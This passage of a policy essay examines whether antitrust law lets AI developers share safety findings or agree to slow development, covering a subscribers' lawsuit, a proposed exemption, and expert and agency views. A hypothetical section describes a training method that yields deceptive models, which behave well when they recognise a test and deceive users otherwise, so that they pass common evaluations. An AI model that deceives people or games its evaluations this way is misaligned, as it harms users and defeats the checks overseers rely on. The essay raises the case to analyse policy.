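- Countries that are not democracies would eventually join, with inspections to check that everyone complied.

Anthropic adopted the step on evaluators by itself, and any developer can do the same without its rivals' agreement. The legal difficulty lies in the agreement among developers in democratic countries. They could agree on a checkpoint, so that a model able to break into computer systems on its own, for example, would have to pass certain tests before its developer went further. Or they could agree to directly limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

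A checkpoint can limit the pace of development, even though it looks like a common test. If a developer can pass it with another month of safety work, it only sets a minimum standard of care, but if nobody yet knows how to pass it, every developer that accepted it has agreed to stop. A court would therefore need to know how hard the test was, as well as what the agreement said.

Amodei expected the developers' discussions to run into legal trouble. He wrote that the government did not have to join them but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

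Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving people confidence in its safety. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei, who wanted the waiver for discussions between companies, because a developer can admit evaluators without consulting anyone.

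On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

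The plaintiffs accept that a developer may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably to show an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest one, because rivals often act alike without agreeing to. Altman's published reply endorsed the idea of pacing but set no limit or date. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down, and had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident.

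The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. If they were right, a company that slows down anyway presumably expects its rivals to do the same. But the signatories also called on governments to act, and antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together. No ruling on the claims seems to have been reported by early December.

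### The exemption in the defence bill

Some senators had taken up the idea of an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The proposal is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The word "sought" in Gold's headline suggests that the exemption was already in doubt.

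Congress had not settled the bill's final text by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties were trying to add limits on selling AI chips to China. It is unclear whether the antitrust exemption is still in the bill. If the final version omits it, supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

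Developers have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The serious disagreement is over this request, since few people object to developers warning one another about dangerous flaws.

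### Does legal doubt stop useful work?

Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter developers from working together on safety. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allowed.

A small legal risk can deter a developer from sharing findings with a rival, because the developer bears all of the risk but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that sharing would bring the developer $2 million and the public $50 million. Its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance that a court will find $100 million of harm and triple it to $300 million. The expected cost of $3 million exceeds the developer's $2 million gain, so it does not share the findings.

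Existing law offers a partial remedy. If the developers register the exchange as joint research, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, which lowers the expected cost to $1 million and makes the exchange worthwhile. That figure excludes lawyers' fees, which a company may have to pay even if it wins.

The amount of sharing that legal doubt prevents is hard to measure, because there is no record of the conversations that lawyers advised against. Some cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. Developers signed an information-sharing agreement and tested one another's models, though these were fairly safe kinds of cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's comments to the agencies support protection for sharing but not for pacing, because the proposal the institute endorsed would deny protection to agreements on output.

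Developers who agree on pace have good reason to fear a lawsuit, so a pacing agreement needs a different defence. Its supporters have to show that competition itself causes the harm. Three developers racing to release a model could be in the same position as the three carmakers in the earlier example, who would each pay 50 for a better exhaust cleaner without gaining any sales. If hurrying also costs each developer 50, agreeing to wait saves them 150 in total.

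Whether their agreement is better than the carmakers' depends on how it affects everyone else. Suppose waiting costs customers 200 but removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do 50,000 of damage to the public. The agreement then prevents an expected loss of 500 and is worth having. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the agreement prevents an expected loss of 50 and does more harm than good. The developers save 150 in both cases, so their support for a slowdown is not good evidence that the danger is large.

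### Is existing law enough?

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested in September that existing law could allow developers to coordinate on safety. He offered a meeting to any leading developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing law can also deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products."

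Their case is strongest for exchanging findings, which resembles the sharing of cyber warnings that the agencies approved in 2014. Developers can also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

Neither a letter nor guidance binds private plaintiffs. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, and an assurance from Woodward would not have prevented it. Courts may find official guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq, but are free to disagree with it. State attorneys general can sue too.

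Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products." That is reasonable if the danger falls mainly on a developer's own customers, who can leave or sue, but less convincing if one company's accident could harm everyone. A careful developer would then lose business to a careless one and still suffer from its accident. But this supports legislation at least as much as a private agreement, because legislation would also apply to the careless developer.

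### Who would the exemption protect?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspects the large developers' motives, saying in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether an exemption would strengthen the biggest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

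Ferguson's combination of regulation and exemption could benefit the leading developers far more than an exemption for pacing alone. The exemption alone would not protect them for long, because if four of them slowed down and a fifth carried on, the fifth would catch up. With regulation as well, they could first agree on rules among themselves, which the government would then impose on everyone. They could choose tests that their own models already pass and that only large companies can afford, and the exemption would stop smaller rivals from challenging how the rules were set.

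This is a good reason to limit an exemption, though not necessarily to refuse one. Congress could require developers to publish their tests, let any company take part, and charge smaller companies less. It could also allow courts to keep hearing complaints from companies that a standard had shut out. These conditions would do little for customers, who would wait longer for better models even if a slowdown treated every developer fairly.

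### What the antitrust experts said

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel of experts how the law should treat developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that these developers need no exemption, but guidance from the agencies would help. Several panel members suggested business review letters, and one added that the agencies would have to reply promptly.

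Some supporters of this answer distrusted the developers or the government. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that today's agencies could do the job but expected Congress to do worse. A panel member who firmly rejected an exemption thought the developers' behaviour had already shown the need for regulation.

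The panel disagreed most sharply about the rule of reason. Most members thought it could separate genuine safety work from harmful agreements. One member objected that agencies and courts should not use it to excuse a loss of competition because of a gain in safety. This member cited the engineers' case and warned that companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals. On that view, guidance can explain which safety work does not restrain competition, but it cannot make a slowdown lawful on the grounds that it is wise.

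At least one expert was willing to consider a formal exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination would otherwise be a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and described the balance of opinion without giving numbers, so its summary is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

### Three developers find a dangerous training method

Suppose three developers use a training method that cuts their costs by a third. They find that it also produces deceptive models, which behave well when a situation looks like a test and badly otherwise.

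The developers can almost certainly tell one another about the problem, because the method, the signs of deception and the experiments that revealed it are technical facts. The exchange becomes doubtful if one of them adds that it has cancelled its spring release, or says how much money the method was saving, because the others could use those facts to plan their own launches and prices. A neutral body could remove such details before passing on the warning.

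After hearing the warning, all three developers may abandon the method. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement, even though the result is the same as if there were one. But the method is cheap and customers cannot easily see the deception, so each developer will be tempted to keep using it and may suspect that the others still are.

The three developers could instead agree not to sell any model that deceives people in more than 1 per cent of test trials. A developer could still keep the method if it found a way to remove the deception. This resembles an ordinary minimum standard, but it becomes doubtful if the three choose the limit to exclude a fourth developer's model, hide the test from that developer, or promise that none of them will release a model until all have passed.

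A deceptive model may pass a common test by recognising when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well when it recognises a trial and deceives people half the time when it does not. If it recognises 90 per cent of the trials, it deceives in 5 per cent of them and fails. If it recognises 99 per cent, it deceives in only 0.5 per cent and passes, although it still deceives people half the time in ordinary use. A common test is usually the safer agreement in law, but here the models that the developers wanted to stop might pass it.

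They may therefore prefer to agree that none of them will use the method. Such an agreement is more doubtful, because it ends competition over a cheaper way to train models. It could also delay a cure. If three developers work independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a cure within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent. If the agreement also bans research on the method, that chance falls to zero.

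The developers would have a respectable defence. Safety standards often rule out a dangerous material, and courts usually weigh such standards under the rule of reason. The defence would be stronger if the ban applied only to models on sale, expired after a year, and was based on published evidence. A judge might still follow the engineers' case and decide that the developers had no right to make this choice for their customers. If the developers also agreed not to train any larger model until they understood deception, that would plainly be an agreement on pace, with little connection to the method that worried them.

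### What a government role would change

| What the government does | Would it protect the three from a subscribers' lawsuit? | Would it bind a fourth developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Issues guidance or a review letter | No, though a court might find it persuasive | No |
| Hosts the developers' talks | No | No |
| Passes an exemption | Yes, for whatever the exemption covers | No |
| Bans the method by law | Largely, because they would be obeying the law | Yes |

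Amodei's essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" as possible forms of support, but mediation is a poor substitute for a waiver. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that oil companies would not gain immunity just because officials had known of and tolerated their scheme. If officials brought the three developers together and watched them agree to drop the method, subscribers could still sue.

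Congress could protect AI developers from antitrust law with a narrow exemption. In 2015 it exempted exchanges of information about cyber threats but kept the ban on price-fixing. A similar exemption for AI could cover a warning that a training method is dangerous without covering an agreement to stop using it. To protect the agreement too, Congress would have to specify how much evidence of danger the developers need, how long they may stop, and who decides when they can start again. The exemption could not protect developers from the European Commission, which has fined carmakers for an agreement that limited technical development.

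Only a legal ban would bind the fourth developer, which might otherwise adopt the cheap method just as the other three gave it up. With a ban, the three also wouldn't have to trust one another. But officials would have to understand the method and act before it spread, and President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Legislation that requires developers to give the government more information is more likely. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Officials might then learn about a deceptive training method from the developers' reports, but they would still need separate authority to ban it.
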